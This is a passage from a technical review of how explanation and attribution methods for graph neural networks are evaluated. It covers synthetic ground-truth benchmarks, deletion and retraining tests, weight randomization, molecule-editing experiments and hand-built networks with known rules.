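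A network can use a bias term to treat one class as the default and look only for evidence of the other. *DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022) presents a graph network whose every step is a decision tree, so that people can read the rule it has learned. When trained to distinguish graphs with a house from graphs with a cycle, the network learned to count the nodes that belong to a house, and to predict "house" if there were five or more and "cycle" otherwise. It classified every test graph correctly without checking for a cycle. Under the benchmark, a correct attribution for a "cycle" graph highlights the cycle, even though the cycle played no part in the network's decision.

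The ground truth may contain more evidence than the network needs. In another of Müller and colleagues' tasks, the network has to identify the nodes of cycles attached to a binary tree. Apart from the root, only cycle nodes have exactly two neighbors, so the network looked for nodes next to a node with two neighbors. Its accuracy was again perfect. Suppose that the cycle has six nodes and that a correct attribution highlights the two that mattered and gives every other node zero. Two of the six cycle nodes then outscore the nodes outside the cycle and four tie with them, so the attribution AUROC is only 2/6 + (4/6 × 1/2), or 0.67, even though the network's predictions and the attribution are both correct.

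House motifs have the same problem. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) shows that the square or the triangle inside the house predicts the class nearly as well as the whole house. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) describes a related case, in which several explanations are valid but the benchmark lists only one. McCloskey and colleagues handle that case by accepting any copy of a repeated fragment, but this does not help when a network needs only part of a fragment.

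A method can sometimes find the ground truth through a trivial explanation, such as highlighting a node's nearest neighbors, without using the neural network. According to the 2023 review, a later comparison by Amara and colleagues found that simple baselines such as PageRank, which scores nodes by their connections, almost always beat the specialized methods on the early synthetic datasets.

If a network predicts poorly, it may not have learned the rule, so a mismatch between the attribution and the ground truth is weak evidence about the attribution method. This conflicts directly with the design of PARC, which depends on weak networks.

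Misaligned architectures force the network to process parts of the graph outside the motif. A correct attribution then includes those parts, which lowers its accuracy score.

Faber and colleagues still tested explanations against ground truth. They objected to the usual alternative, deleting parts of the graph, and built three synthetic benchmarks meant to make the network use the evidence they expect. In one, the label of each node is its distance from the nearest infected node, and the ground truth is the path between them. Gradient-based methods had mixed results, two methods designed for graphs did poorly, and no method did well on all three benchmarks. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) applied their recommendations in a generator of synthetic graphs. In its tests, explanation methods failed when the ground truth covered many nodes and edges.

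### What PARC measures

PARC tests the network and the attribution method together, so a low attribution AUROC could be the fault of either.

A simplified version makes this precise. Suppose that an attribution merely marks each atom as used or unused, and let d be the share of atoms on which two markings differ. Write E for the attribution, M for the atoms that the network really uses and G for the ground truth. By the triangle inequality,

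|d(E, G) − d(M, G)| ≤ d(E, M)

If the network's atoms differ from the ground truth on 30% of the molecule, and the attribution is wrong about the network on 5%, then the attribution differs from the ground truth on between 25% and 35%. The formula resembles the one for extracted rules, except that a faithful attribution must follow d(M, G), the difference between the network's atoms and the ground truth, while faithful rules must follow the network's accuracy. Because the formula for attributions does not include predictive accuracy, attributions track it only if networks that predict better also rely more on the right features.

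Suppose that a developer trains four pneumonia detectors, each relying more than the last on the hospital's stamp on the X-ray. The stamp also correlates with pneumonia in the test set, so accuracy rises from each detector to the next. One attribution method always shows exactly what the network used. Another outlines the same area of lung every time, regardless of the network.

| Network | A | B | C | D | PARC |
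|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive accuracy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | |
| Attribution accuracy, faithful method | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Attribution accuracy, fixed outline | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

For the faithful method, all six pairs of networks are in the wrong order, so PARC is (0 − 6)/6 = −1, the lowest possible value. The fixed outline scores 0, like the program that highlights every benzene ring. Such methods cannot earn a high PARC score, but in this series the useless method still scores higher than the perfect one.

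Something like the fixed outline has occurred in practice. In *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, Zhao et al. (2023) trained one graph network on clean data and another on data in which each motif tended to appear with a particular kind of background graph. PGExplainer, a popular explanation method, gave similar explanations for both networks, highlighting the motifs each time. It would have scored well on the biased network if its explanations had been compared with the motifs, even though they did not reveal the bias. Zhao et al. could not say exactly how much the biased network relied on the background, so the size of the failure is uncertain.

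An accurate network can also have poor attributions because of how the network itself works. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, designed image networks that compute a weight for every pixel and predict from the weighted sum. The weights are the attribution, so they account for the prediction by construction. One version classified synthetic shapes with high accuracy, but its weights located the shapes at close to chance level. Lobet and Chiaromonte explain that the early layers had already computed the answer and passed it on to the weights, which therefore did not need to form a meaningful picture. Versions with a more suitable design located the shapes much better. The attributions are not quite perfectly faithful, because the weight on one pixel can depend on the content of other pixels.

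Comparing heatmaps with outlines drawn by people raises the same difficulty. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) argue in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* that this comparison mainly evaluates the image classifier, and only secondarily the explanation method.

### How far synthetic tasks limit the problem

The molecular tasks of 2020 avoid much of this problem, because their balanced datasets make it hard to predict well without learning something close to the rule. Randomly shuffling labels weakens every correlation between atoms and labels, so it creates no new shortcut, and the rule remains the best predictor until the labels are completely random. Networks trained on cleaner labels should therefore rely more on the right atoms.

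Comparing methods is also fairer than judging each one by its own score. All the methods are applied to the same networks, so d(M, G) is the same for each, and a difference in PARC, such as CAM's lead over gradient times input, has to come from the methods.

A high PARC on shuffled labels could still be misleading. A program could highlight every benzene ring and then add random noise to the scores, with less noise the more confident the network is. Its attribution accuracy would rise with the network's accuracy, although it has no information about which atoms the network uses. The planted-shortcut experiment would expose this flaw because its ground truth includes an irrelevant fragment that the program would never highlight.

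Balancing does not stop a network from recognizing a ring by half of its atoms, or from treating one class as the default. More importantly, PARC ranks methods correctly only if the better networks rely more on the ground truth. If they rely on it less, as in the pneumonia example, the most faithful method ranks last. Researchers can design a dataset so that better networks are likely to rely more on the ground truth, but on ordinary data, where shortcuts are common, they usually cannot check whether this is so. PARC is therefore a reasonable way to compare methods on carefully designed tasks, but a poor definition of a good attribution.

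### Proofs that equal accuracy allows unequal explanations

*When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) proves several theorems on how prediction and explanation can diverge. It compares a generic model with a personalized one that also receives personal attributes, such as age or race. Both models are Bayes optimal, meaning no model with the same inputs could predict better.

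Their measures of explanation quality need no ground truth. *Sufficiency* error is how often the prediction changes when the model receives only the highest-scoring features. *Comprehensiveness* is how often it changes when the model receives everything except those features. A good explanation has low sufficiency error and high comprehensiveness.

The first theorem is that two such models can predict equally well even though the personalized one has better explanations by both measures. The proof uses an example in which X₁ and X₂ are independent and uniform between −1/2 and 1/2. The label is 1 if X₁ + X₂ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the personal attribute S equals the label. The generic model predicts the label from the sign of X₁ + X₂, and the personalized model outputs S, so both are always right.

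If we keep only each model's most important feature, the personalized model still has S and never changes its prediction, so its sufficiency error is 0. The generic model has only X₁ and uses its sign. Its prediction changes when X₂ has the opposite sign (probability 1/2) and is larger in size than X₁ (probability 1/2), so its sufficiency error is 1/4. If we instead remove the most important feature, the generic model's prediction changes a quarter of the time. The personalized model's prediction changes half the time, because without S it is no better than chance.

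Two further theorems show that adding personal attributes can make explanations worse without changing accuracy, and can improve explanations for some groups of people while worsening them for others.

These existence proofs establish that accuracy does not determine explanation quality, but not how often the two diverge in practice, and they do not involve a ground-truth attribution. The example also reveals a weakness in the measures. Both of its attributions are correct, but the generic model scores worse because it depends equally on two features, and no single feature can stand in for both. Sufficiency scores therefore depend on the model as well as the attribution method, much as PARC scores do.

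Cornelis and colleagues also found that if the outcome is a weighted sum of independent features plus noise, a personalized model cannot change in accuracy without changing in sufficiency or comprehensiveness. For these numerical predictions, both measures use squared differences, and their sum is the variance of the model's predictions. When the squared prediction error falls, that variance grows by the same amount.

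Even in the setting where the theorem guarantees a link, a better model can have a worse explanation. Take Y = 2X₁ + X₂ + S + noise, where X₁, X₂ and S each have a variance of 1. Adding S to the model lowers the squared error by 1. If the explanation keeps only X₁, comprehensiveness stays at 4, but the sufficiency error rises from 1 to 2 because the model now uses another feature that the explanation leaves out.

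The team then tested the idea on hospital records, using IG to explain predictions of how long patients would stay in intensive care. Adding age and race reduced the prediction error in all four patient groups, but comprehensiveness fell in both groups of patients over 45. A second version predicted only whether a stay would exceed three days. For effects as small as the ones the team was looking for, any statistical test would have had at least a 40% probability of error, so the apparent divergences in that version are weak evidence.

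### Deleting features

Researchers usually test faithfulness to the model by deleting the features with the highest scores and observing how the output changes. If the scores are right, the output should change quickly.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) use a version of this test for graphs. They argue that explanations must reflect the behavior of the model, which may have learned patterns that differ from human labels. Their test, called pertinence, removes edges in order of their scores until the prediction flips or 100 edges are gone, then repeats the process many times in random order. Pertinence is the share of steps at which the attribution's order has lowered the output more than the random order has. For example, the outputs after each of four deletions might be 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 in the attribution's order, and 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6 in a random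 order. The attribution's order gives a lower output at three of the four steps and the same output at one, so pertinence is 0.75. For node features, the test replaces values with those from a graph with a different prediction.

Nerini and colleagues applied the test to eight methods on ten tasks, with two-layer GCNs and GATs. These are their averages for tasks in which the network classifies nodes:

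| Method | Pertinence, node features | Pertinence, edges |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Gradient times input | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 |

A random order would score about 0.5 if there were no ties. Ties count as failures, so a score somewhat below 0.5 does not necessarily mean the attribution is worse than random.

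Gradient times input does far better here than in the 2020 experiments, where its accuracy on GCNs trained to detect benzene showed no relation to the networks' own accuracy. The tasks differ, and networks with only two layers may be close enough to linear that a single gradient works almost as well as the gradients along IG's whole path. Nerini and colleagues did not test CAM or Grad-CAM, the methods that tracked network accuracy best in 2020.

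Deletion tests have two main weaknesses, both raised by Faber and colleagues. The first is that they can miss redundant evidence. If either motif A or motif B is enough to put a graph in a class, and the graph contains both, removing A changes nothing. A then appears unimportant, although the network may rely on it. The second is that deletion creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. The network's output for a photograph with gray patches or a molecule with a missing bond may fall for that reason alone.

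Which method does best also depends on the details of the comparison. The 2023 review describes a deletion-based comparison on ten real datasets in which the plain gradient did best. In another, on different datasets, SubgraphX, which searches for the most influential part of a graph, clearly outperformed the other methods.

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) reports that scores based on keeping and deleting parts of the graph ranked methods much as ground truth did on three datasets. This is some reassurance, but the two approaches should agree when the network has learned the intended rule, so the result is little evidence about networks that have learned something else. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* examines networks that select part of the graph as their explanation and then classify from it. It reports that many of them can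 predict perfectly while giving explanations unrelated to how they infer the label, and that most measures of faithfulness can fail to detect this.

### Retraining after deletion

Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image and trains a new network on the result. Because the new network is trained on altered images, a drop in accuracy should mean that the deleted pixels carried information. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a network trained on images with 90% of their pixels removed at random still reached about 64% accuracy, compared with 77% on intact images. Much of the damage in ordinary deletion tests may therefore come from unfamiliarity. Under ROAR, plain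 gradients and IG identified important pixels no better than random selection.

Retraining changes what the test measures, however, because the new network need not use the same features as the old one. Suppose that fragments P and Q always occur together and the original network uses only P, so a faithful attribution highlights P. When P is removed from the data, the new network learns to use Q and is just as accurate, so ROAR scores the attribution as worthless. In Chen and colleagues' terms, ROAR is then testing the attribution against the data rather than the model.

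Yao Rong and colleagues found another flaw in 2022. The shape of the deleted area can itself reveal the class. If the gap has the outline of a bird, for instance, a retrained network can learn to identify the class from that outline. A precise attribution may then appear worse than a vague one.

*GInX-Eval* (2023) adapts the approach to graphs by continuing to train the existing network on graphs without their top-scoring edges. It includes a random ranking, the ground truth and the ground truth reversed for comparison. Many popular methods, including gradient-based ones, did no better than random. This doesn't necessarily contradict Nerini and colleagues' results for gradients, because pertinence depends on the network as it is, while the GInX-Eval score depends on whether the network can learn to do without the deleted edges.

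### Randomizing the weights

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simpler check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the heatmaps before and after. If a heatmap barely changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same heatmap even after the upper layers were randomized. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector.

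Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues used a similar control with untrained networks, but they compared the scores with the ground truth. Adebayo and colleagues needed only the two heatmaps, so their check works on any network.

Passing the randomization test proves little, since a method that produced new random scores each time would also pass. Alexander Binder and colleagues confirmed in 2023 that uninformative heatmaps can do very well on such tests. They also found that failing is weaker evidence against a method than it seems. The lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the procedure, and channels with strong signals tend to keep influencing the output even when the layers above them are random, so a faithful heatmap should change only partly. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the original failures were due to the choice of images and tasks.

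Tests of faithfulness to the model can also give conflicting results. Guided backpropagation failed the randomization check on image networks, yet its edge pertinence in Nerini and colleagues' node classification tasks was 0.84, almost the same as IG's. The networks and data were very different, so neither result refutes the other, but a developer who ran only one test could judge the method faithful or unfaithful depending on which test it was.

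## When an attribution misses the known cause, is the model or the method at fault?

McCloskey and colleagues faced this question when they scored IG on their 16 synthetic binding rules. For each rule they trained a graph convolution network and an MPNN, then compared IG's scores with the fragments in the rule. All but two of the 32 networks had a predictive AUROC of 0.99 or more, but many of the attributions were poor. Five of the rules show the range:

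| Binding rule | Graph convolution: prediction | Graph convolution: attribution | MPNN: prediction | MPNN: attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Naphthalene and no primary amine | 0.999 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Fluoride and unbranched alkane and (primary amine or no alcohol) | 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

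Attribution accuracy fell as the rules got longer. It was at least 0.97 for rules with one fragment, and between 0.60 and 0.93 for rules with three or four.

### Editing molecules to test the network

McCloskey and colleagues tested whether the networks had failed to learn the rules or IG had misattributed their predictions. They looked for molecules that a network classified correctly even though IG highlighted atoms outside the rule. Using the misplaced scores as a guide, they made small changes to these molecules that kept the rule satisfied. A network that had learned the rule would still predict binding.

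One molecule had the primary amine, ether and phenyl that the binding rule required, and the network gave it a 0.97 probability of binding. Integrated gradients attributed part of that prediction to ring atoms that were not in the rule. The team altered those atoms and inserted a carbon between them and the amine. The edited molecule still had all three fragments, but the network gave it a probability of only 0.20.

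A second molecule satisfied the last rule in the table, but IG had highlighted the carbon of a carbonyl group, which the rule doesn't mention. When the team changed the carbonyl's double bond to a single bond, the predicted probability fell from 0.97 to 0.018. This edit would normally create an alcohol, which the rule allows only if the molecule also has a primary amine. The network may have learned to reject alcohols without learning the exception for amines. That would still be an error in the network, but it would not confirm that the carbonyl's high score was correct.

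The team found at least one successful edit for every rule without a high attribution AUROC, and concluded that the networks had not learned those rules. Balancing the data had not prevented this, because fragments outside the rule could still correlate with the label in the ZINC database. The test molecules came from the same database, so the team could not detect the problem from the test scores.

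An edit can also break the rule while barely changing the prediction. The team used the hypothesis that a molecule binds to ADRB2, a receptor protein, if it has a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain attached to a charged amine. They relabeled about 15,000 molecules by this rule and trained a network that reached a predictive AUROC of 1.0. The attribution AUROC was 0.11, far below chance, and IG consistently highlighted only the charged nitrogen group. The rule covers nine atoms, so ranking the nitrogen first and the other eight below everything else in the molecule would give a score of 1/9, or about 0.11. When the team edited a molecule so that it no longer satisfied the rule, the predicted probability fell only from 0.999 to 0.995.

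These edits prove that the networks were wrong about some molecules, but they are weaker evidence that IG explained the networks correctly. McCloskey and colleagues took IG's faithfulness "as a given" and treated the successful edits as confirmation of it. But small edits can cause wrong predictions in many networks, and the team did not report how often their attempts failed or whether edits to low-scoring atoms would have worked as well. The first edit also changed two things at once, so the highlighted atoms may not have caused the drop.

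IG might also do worse on longer rules even when the model has learned them. A rule with three required fragments depends on how the fragments combine, and the team acknowledges that a list of separate scores cannot represent such interactions. The decline in attribution accuracy could therefore be due to either the model or IG.

### The same problem without gradients

*Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (Sundar and Colwell, 2020) reports a similar result with different models and a different attribution method. The models take a molecular fingerprint, a list of 2,048 zeros and ones that record which small fragments a molecule contains. Sundar and Colwell built four datasets, each with 600 active and 600 inactive molecules, in which a molecule is active if it contains three particular fragments. They trained naive Bayes, logistic regression and random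 forest models on each dataset.

Because a random forest has no gradients, the researchers used sufficient input subsets. This method looks for a set of fingerprint entries that keeps the prediction within about one percentage point of its original value when every other entry is set to zero. An atom's score is the number of fragments in the set that contain it.

Many of the models predicted very well, but their attributions matched the rules poorly and varied widely between molecules. Logistic regression tended to miss atoms in the rule, while random forests tended to include atoms outside it. As in the earlier study, Sundar and Colwell used the misplaced scores to design molecules that fooled the models.

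They also traced the errors to the data. One rule required a benzene ring, an alkyne and a hydroxyl group, but benzene was not among the 20 features most correlated with activity, so a model could do well while giving it little weight. When they added inactive molecules that contained some but not all of the required fragments, the attributions missed fewer of the right atoms. The attribution method had not changed, so the improvement must have come from the models. This is better evidence against the models than the edits alone, because they found a cause and removed it.

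The attributions still included irrelevant atoms. Ethers, for example, often occur with benzene rings and alkynes in ZINC, so they correlated with activity even though the rule did not involve them. After Sundar and Colwell corrected for how often fragments occur together in the database as a whole, the strongest remaining correlations were among the three fragments in the rule.

However, the method may be at fault for scoring some of the irrelevant atoms as important. Several fragments can share one fingerprint entry, and the scoring counts all of them as important even if the model learned to use the entry because of only one. Sundar and Colwell divided each model's attribution score by the score of the same model trained on random labels, which should reduce this effect but may not remove it.

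### Networks that follow a known rule

Researchers can show that an attribution method is at fault only if they already know how the network works. In *A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers*, Monti et al. (2024) designed three types of "white-box" network that classify the nodes of a graph by a transparent rule. They proved that exactly the features they had designed to be important can change a node's class. When they ran existing explanation methods on these networks, the results often depended in unexpected ways on technical details that a user could easily overlook.

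Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025), in *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, did the same for edges. Their network imitates label propagation, in which each node takes the majority label of its neighbors. They call a set of edges important if removing it changes the prediction but removing any smaller part of it does not. A correct attribution must score every edge in such a set above every other edge.

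Suppose a node has three neighbors, two labeled A and one labeled B, and the network predicts A. Removing either A edge produces a tie, which counts as overturning the prediction, so both A edges are important. The B edge is not, because removing it only makes A more certain. Yet the B edge affects the output, and someone looking for evidence against the prediction might want it highlighted. Even when researchers know exactly how the network calculates its output, they still have to decide what counts as a correct attribution.

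The team tested the methods on networks of scientific papers linked by citations. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which penalizes false alarms heavily when few edges are important, on a scale where 100 is perfect. IG averaged 99.5 on Cora, a small dataset, and 92.1 on OGBN-ArXiv, a larger and denser one. On OGBN-ArXiv, GNNExplainer scored 95.3 and layer-wise relevance propagation 97.5, but deconvolution, another method that works backward through the network, scored only 65.7.

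In a two-layer network, a distant node can affect the target only through one of the target's neighbors. In one recurring error, the methods credited the edge from the distant node to the neighbor even when the edge from the neighbor to the target was unimportant. Nerini and colleagues corrected this by lowering the score of any edge that leads only into an unimportant one. On OGBN-ArXiv, the correction raised IG to 96.9 and deconvolution to 96.2.

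The second error was numerical. On dense graphs, many scores from deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation were so close to zero that they were hard to tell apart. Multiplying the network's weights by a constant below 1 largely solved the problem without changing which class the network predicted for any node.

### Fourteen hand-built molecular networks

*WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński et al., 2026) extends this approach to real molecules, using 14 graph networks with weights set by hand so that each detects a particular chemical motif. The networks were never trained, so they cannot have learned a shortcut from training data.

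Each atom starts with a code for its element and its number of hydrogens, and each bond with a code for its type. The message from atom i to atom j is a product of three terms:

message = ReLU(xᵢ · W_from) × ReLU(xⱼ · W_to) × ReLU(e · W_edge)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ describe the two atoms, e describes the bond, and the weights W determine which combinations of atoms and bond produce a message. The message is zero if any term is zero, so the multiplication works like a logical "and". For example, one set of weights might send a message only across a double bond from an oxygen to a carbon with one hydrogen. Each atom then adds up its incoming messages, adds a constant called a bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. The bias lets the network count neighbors, so that with a bias of −3, a feature switches on only if at least four neighbors send a message of 1.

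Pattern 12, an aldehyde group, needs one layer. One feature marks carbons that have one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen, and another marks carbons that have one hydrogen and a single bond to some other atom. The aldehyde group is present if both features are on at the same carbon. Larger motifs need more layers, up to seven, to combine small pieces into bigger ones.

After the last layer, the network has to decide whether any atom has all of its features switched on. Matuszek and colleagues built two versions of this readout. Both first multiply the final features of each atom i, which gives a product pᵢ that is positive only if every feature is on:

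r₁ = the largest pᵢ in the molecule

r₂ = ReLU(1 − ∏ᵢ ReLU(1 − pᵢ))

In r₂, an atom with a product of 1 or more contributes a factor of zero, which makes the whole product zero and the output 1. If every pᵢ is zero, all the factors are 1 and the output is 0.

The team tested each network on more than five million molecules without the motif, including many that resembled it. They also tested it on the available molecules with the motif, which ranged from 24 for Pattern 3 to about five million for the most common motifs. The networks made no errors with either readout. The ground truth for the attributions is every atom in every copy of the motif, including neighbors that only have to be present.

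### Results by method

The table gives the mean attribution AUROC across the 14 networks and the number of networks for which a method ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule:

| Method | Mean AUROC, r₁ | Mean AUROC, r₂ | Perfect networks, r₁ | Perfect networks, r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.971 | 0.999 | 1 | 11 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 | 1 | 0 |
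| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 | 1 | 0 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0 | 0 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 | 0 | 1 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0 | 0 |

The two readouts cause different problems for gradients. With r₁, only the atom with the largest product affects the output, so if a molecule contains two copies of the motif, one gets all the attribution and the other gets none. With r₂, the output has already leveled off at 1, so the plain gradient and gradient times input return only zeros, while IG still captures the earlier rise.

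Matuszek and colleagues write that gradient-based methods, including the plain gradient and gradient times input, significantly outperform GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. Their results support this for r₁ but not for r₂, where those two gradient methods score 0.500 and GNNExplainer and PGExplainer score 0.536. They also discuss IG's errors under r₂ only for Patterns 4 and 5, and do not explain its errors on Pattern 1, where it failed to rank the atoms perfectly in 39 of 7,660 molecules.

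Shapley value sampling, which averages over random orders of adding features, had a high mean score but was rarely perfect. On Pattern 3, the largest motif, it ranked the atoms perfectly in only 3 of 22 molecules. Larger samples improved its results, so at least part of its error comes from estimating the values, not from how they are defined.

GNNExplainer, which searches for a small part of the graph that preserves the prediction, did no better than chance on 13 of the 14 networks. The team tried 50,000 combinations of its settings on one molecule with Pattern 14, and none produced a correct attribution. Yet in the 2025 edge benchmark, the same method averaged 99.1 out of 100 on Cora. Both benchmarks used networks with known rules, so a shortcut can't explain either result. The quality of a method's attributions depends heavily on the network.

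PGExplainer's failure has a clearer cause. It trains a second network to score each edge from the final states of the two atoms that the edge joins. In the hand-built networks, most atoms end up with a final state of zero, whether or not they belong to the motif. The second network can therefore receive the same input for an edge inside the motif as for one outside it, and no amount of training would make it score those two edges differently.

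PGExplainer did well on Pattern 12 but learned a shortcut of its own. The network requires two features, but in nearly all molecules the first implies the second, so PGExplainer relied on the first alone and highlighted any edge next to a carbon that had it. This failed on formyl anions, unusual fragments in which the carbon has the first feature but not the second.

### How IG credits an atom that changes nothing

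With r₂, IG made errors on about 15% of the molecules with Pattern 4 (173 of 1,137) and on two of the 31 with Pattern 5. In one of those two, a carbon outside the motif scored higher than a nitrogen group inside it. Matuszek and colleagues varied that carbon's features from zero to full strength while keeping the rest of the molecule intact, and the output did not change.

A small invented function shows how this can happen. Let a stand for the motif and c for an irrelevant atom, each either 0 (absent) or 1 (present), and let

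F = min(1, ReLU(4a + c − 3))

For a real molecule, c never changes the output, because F is 1 whenever the motif is present and 0 whenever it is absent. But IG starts from a baseline of zero and increases a and c together. At position α on the path, the sum inside the ReLU is 5α − 3, so the output starts to rise at α = 0.6 and reaches 1 at α = 0.8. Over that stretch, the gradient is 4 for a and 1 for c. Multiplying each by the length of the stretch, 0.2, gives a score of 0.8 for a and 0.2 for c. IG gives c a positive score because c helps the network reach its threshold when the motif is only partly present.

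The errors on Pattern 4 follow the same course through a longer chain. The motif includes a nitrogen attached to three carbons. In the molecule that Matuszek and colleagues analyze, the nitrogen also has a fourth carbon, a methyl group that is not part of the motif. One feature in the first layer checks whether a nitrogen has at least four carbon neighbors. On IG's path, the carbon, the nitrogen and the bond between them are all scaled by α, so each message is α × α × α, and the feature has the value

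ReLU(4α³ − 3)

This is zero until α reaches about 0.91. After that, a slight increase in any of the four carbons, including the methyl, raises the feature. The increase passes to a second feature at the nitrogen, then to two features at atoms further along the motif, and finally to the output. The later steps also have thresholds, so the methyl's gradient appears only around α = 0.96 and peaks near 0.98. Even over this short range, the gradient is large enough to rank the methyl above two atoms that belong to the motif.

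It is debatable whether IG is wrong in this case. The hand-built network has two separate circuits, one for nitrogens with three carbons and one for nitrogens with four. The prediction comes from the circuit that counts the methyl, though the network would switch to the other circuit and still detect the motif if the methyl were removed. At intermediate strengths of the methyl, the output drops to 0, apparently because neither circuit works properly. The methyl therefore matters to the network's calculation on this molecule, even though it is irrelevant to the rule. The Pattern 5 example is a clearer error because the carbon had no effect on the output at any strength.

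IG satisfies its axioms in both cases. One axiom requires a score of zero for features on which the function never depends, but these functions do depend on the extra atoms when the inputs are fractions. Almost all the inputs on IG's path have fractional atoms, although no real molecule does.

### Same predictions, different attributions

If IG's errors come from partial inputs, it should be possible to make them worse without changing any prediction on a real molecule. Matuszek and colleagues did this for Pattern 12. They replaced the one-layer network with a six-layer one that detects the motif by the same rule. Four of the layers only pass the features along. To do so, each of these layers checks that an atom is connected to another atom, which is true of every atom in an ordinary molecule.

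The check never affects the answer, but it makes the calculation depend on all the neighbors. When the inputs are fractions, a weaker neighbor weakens the signal, so the neighbors receive credit. IG ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 molecules with the original network, but in only 7.6% with the new one. Its mean AUROC on the new network was still 0.97 because the motif atoms usually outranked most of the others.

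The axiom of implementation invariance does not prevent this, because the two networks agree on real molecules but not on fractional inputs. PGExplainer's results changed on two more rewritten networks for the same motif. It was perfect for every molecule on one network, but for only 5% of molecules on the other, which moves the final signal from the carbon to its neighbors.

The team also built a network from a standard type of graph layer to check whether their results were due to the unusual design. This network detects fluorine together with a carbonyl group, much like one of McCloskey and colleagues' rules, and made no errors on about a million molecules. IG had a mean attribution AUROC of 0.71 and ranked the atoms perfectly in none of 9,999 molecules.

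IG identified the fluorine and the carbonyl's carbon but missed the oxygen and the atom attached to the fluorine. The network represents oxygen as a list of zeros, which is also how IG's baseline represents a missing atom. The oxygen's input is therefore the same in the baseline and the real molecule, so IG assigns it zero attribution. The atom attached to the fluorine matters because it is there to receive the fluorine's message, whichever element it is.

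This weakens the case against the 2018 networks. Their attribution AUROCs on the fluoride-and-carbonyl rule were 0.77 and 0.61, and here a network that follows the rule correctly gets 0.71. The numbers are not directly comparable, because the 2018 ground truth left out the atom next to the fluorine. Under that ground truth, an attribution that highlights only the fluorine and the carbonyl carbon, and gives every other atom zero, would find two of the three correct atoms and score 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2), or 0.83. That is still well below 1, so a low score on this rule is not enough to conclude that a network learned the wrong thing.

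### Where the blame can fall

The hand-built networks prove that a method can fail on a network that works correctly. Matuszek and colleagues stress that these networks do not show how often this happens in trained networks, and they warn against using their benchmark to rank methods. Training is unlikely to produce the exact thresholds and many zeros that caused problems for GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, but trained networks probably contain a lot of redundant computation, like the layers that blurred IG's scores. Ordinary message passing cannot reliably detect specific rings, so the 14 motifs include none and the benchmark has no counterpart to the 2020 benzene task.

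Editing molecules, by contrast, can show that the network is at fault, and it works on any trained network. If an edit keeps the rule satisfied but flips the prediction, the network has not fully learned the rule, regardless of what IG shows. Edits cannot rule out an error in the method, because the network and the method can both be wrong on the same molecule. For example, a network might rely partly on the wrong ring while IG overlooks an oxygen that the network does use. The attribution AUROC combines the two errors, so PARC cannot separate them either.

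For a single trained network, the most informative edit changes the fragment the attribution missed. Suppose IG gives no credit to the phenyl in a molecule that needs an amine, an ether and a phenyl to bind. A chemist could replace the phenyl with a similar group that breaks the rule. If the network still predicts binding with the same confidence, as happened with ADRB2, it probably did not need the phenyl, and IG was right to leave it out. If its confidence drops sharply, the network was probably using the phenyl and IG missed it. Neither outcome is conclusive. The network might have a backup circuit like the one for Pattern 4, which changing other parts of the molecule at the same time might expose. It might also react to something unfamiliar about the replacement, so trying several replacements would help.

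## Do more accurate graph networks give more accurate attributions?

In the 2020 experiments, CAM had a high PARC on networks that ranged from useless to nearly perfect. Later researchers have mostly studied networks that work reasonably well. Some compare different models on the same molecules, which helps show whether a better network will have better heatmaps. Others compare the molecules that one network predicts well with those it predicts badly, which helps show when a chemist should trust a given heatmap. Better networks can have better heatmaps even if each network's heatmaps are no better on the molecules it predicts well, and the reverse is also possible.

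### Well-predicted and badly predicted molecules

The clearest sign since 2020 that attribution accuracy tracks model accuracy comes from X-ray absorption spectra. When a molecule absorbs an X-ray, an electron jumps from a core orbital, close to one atom's nucleus, to an empty "virtual" orbital that may spread over several atoms. Each peak in the spectrum reflects one or more of these jumps, and chemists want to know which atoms contribute to each peak. In *Integrating Explainability into Graph Neural Network Models*, Kotobi, Singh and colleagues (2023) calculated the spectra of 56,000 small organic molecules from quantum mechanics. They then trained three graph networks (a GCN, a Graph Net and GATv2, a revised graph attention network) to predict the height of each spectrum at 100 energies.

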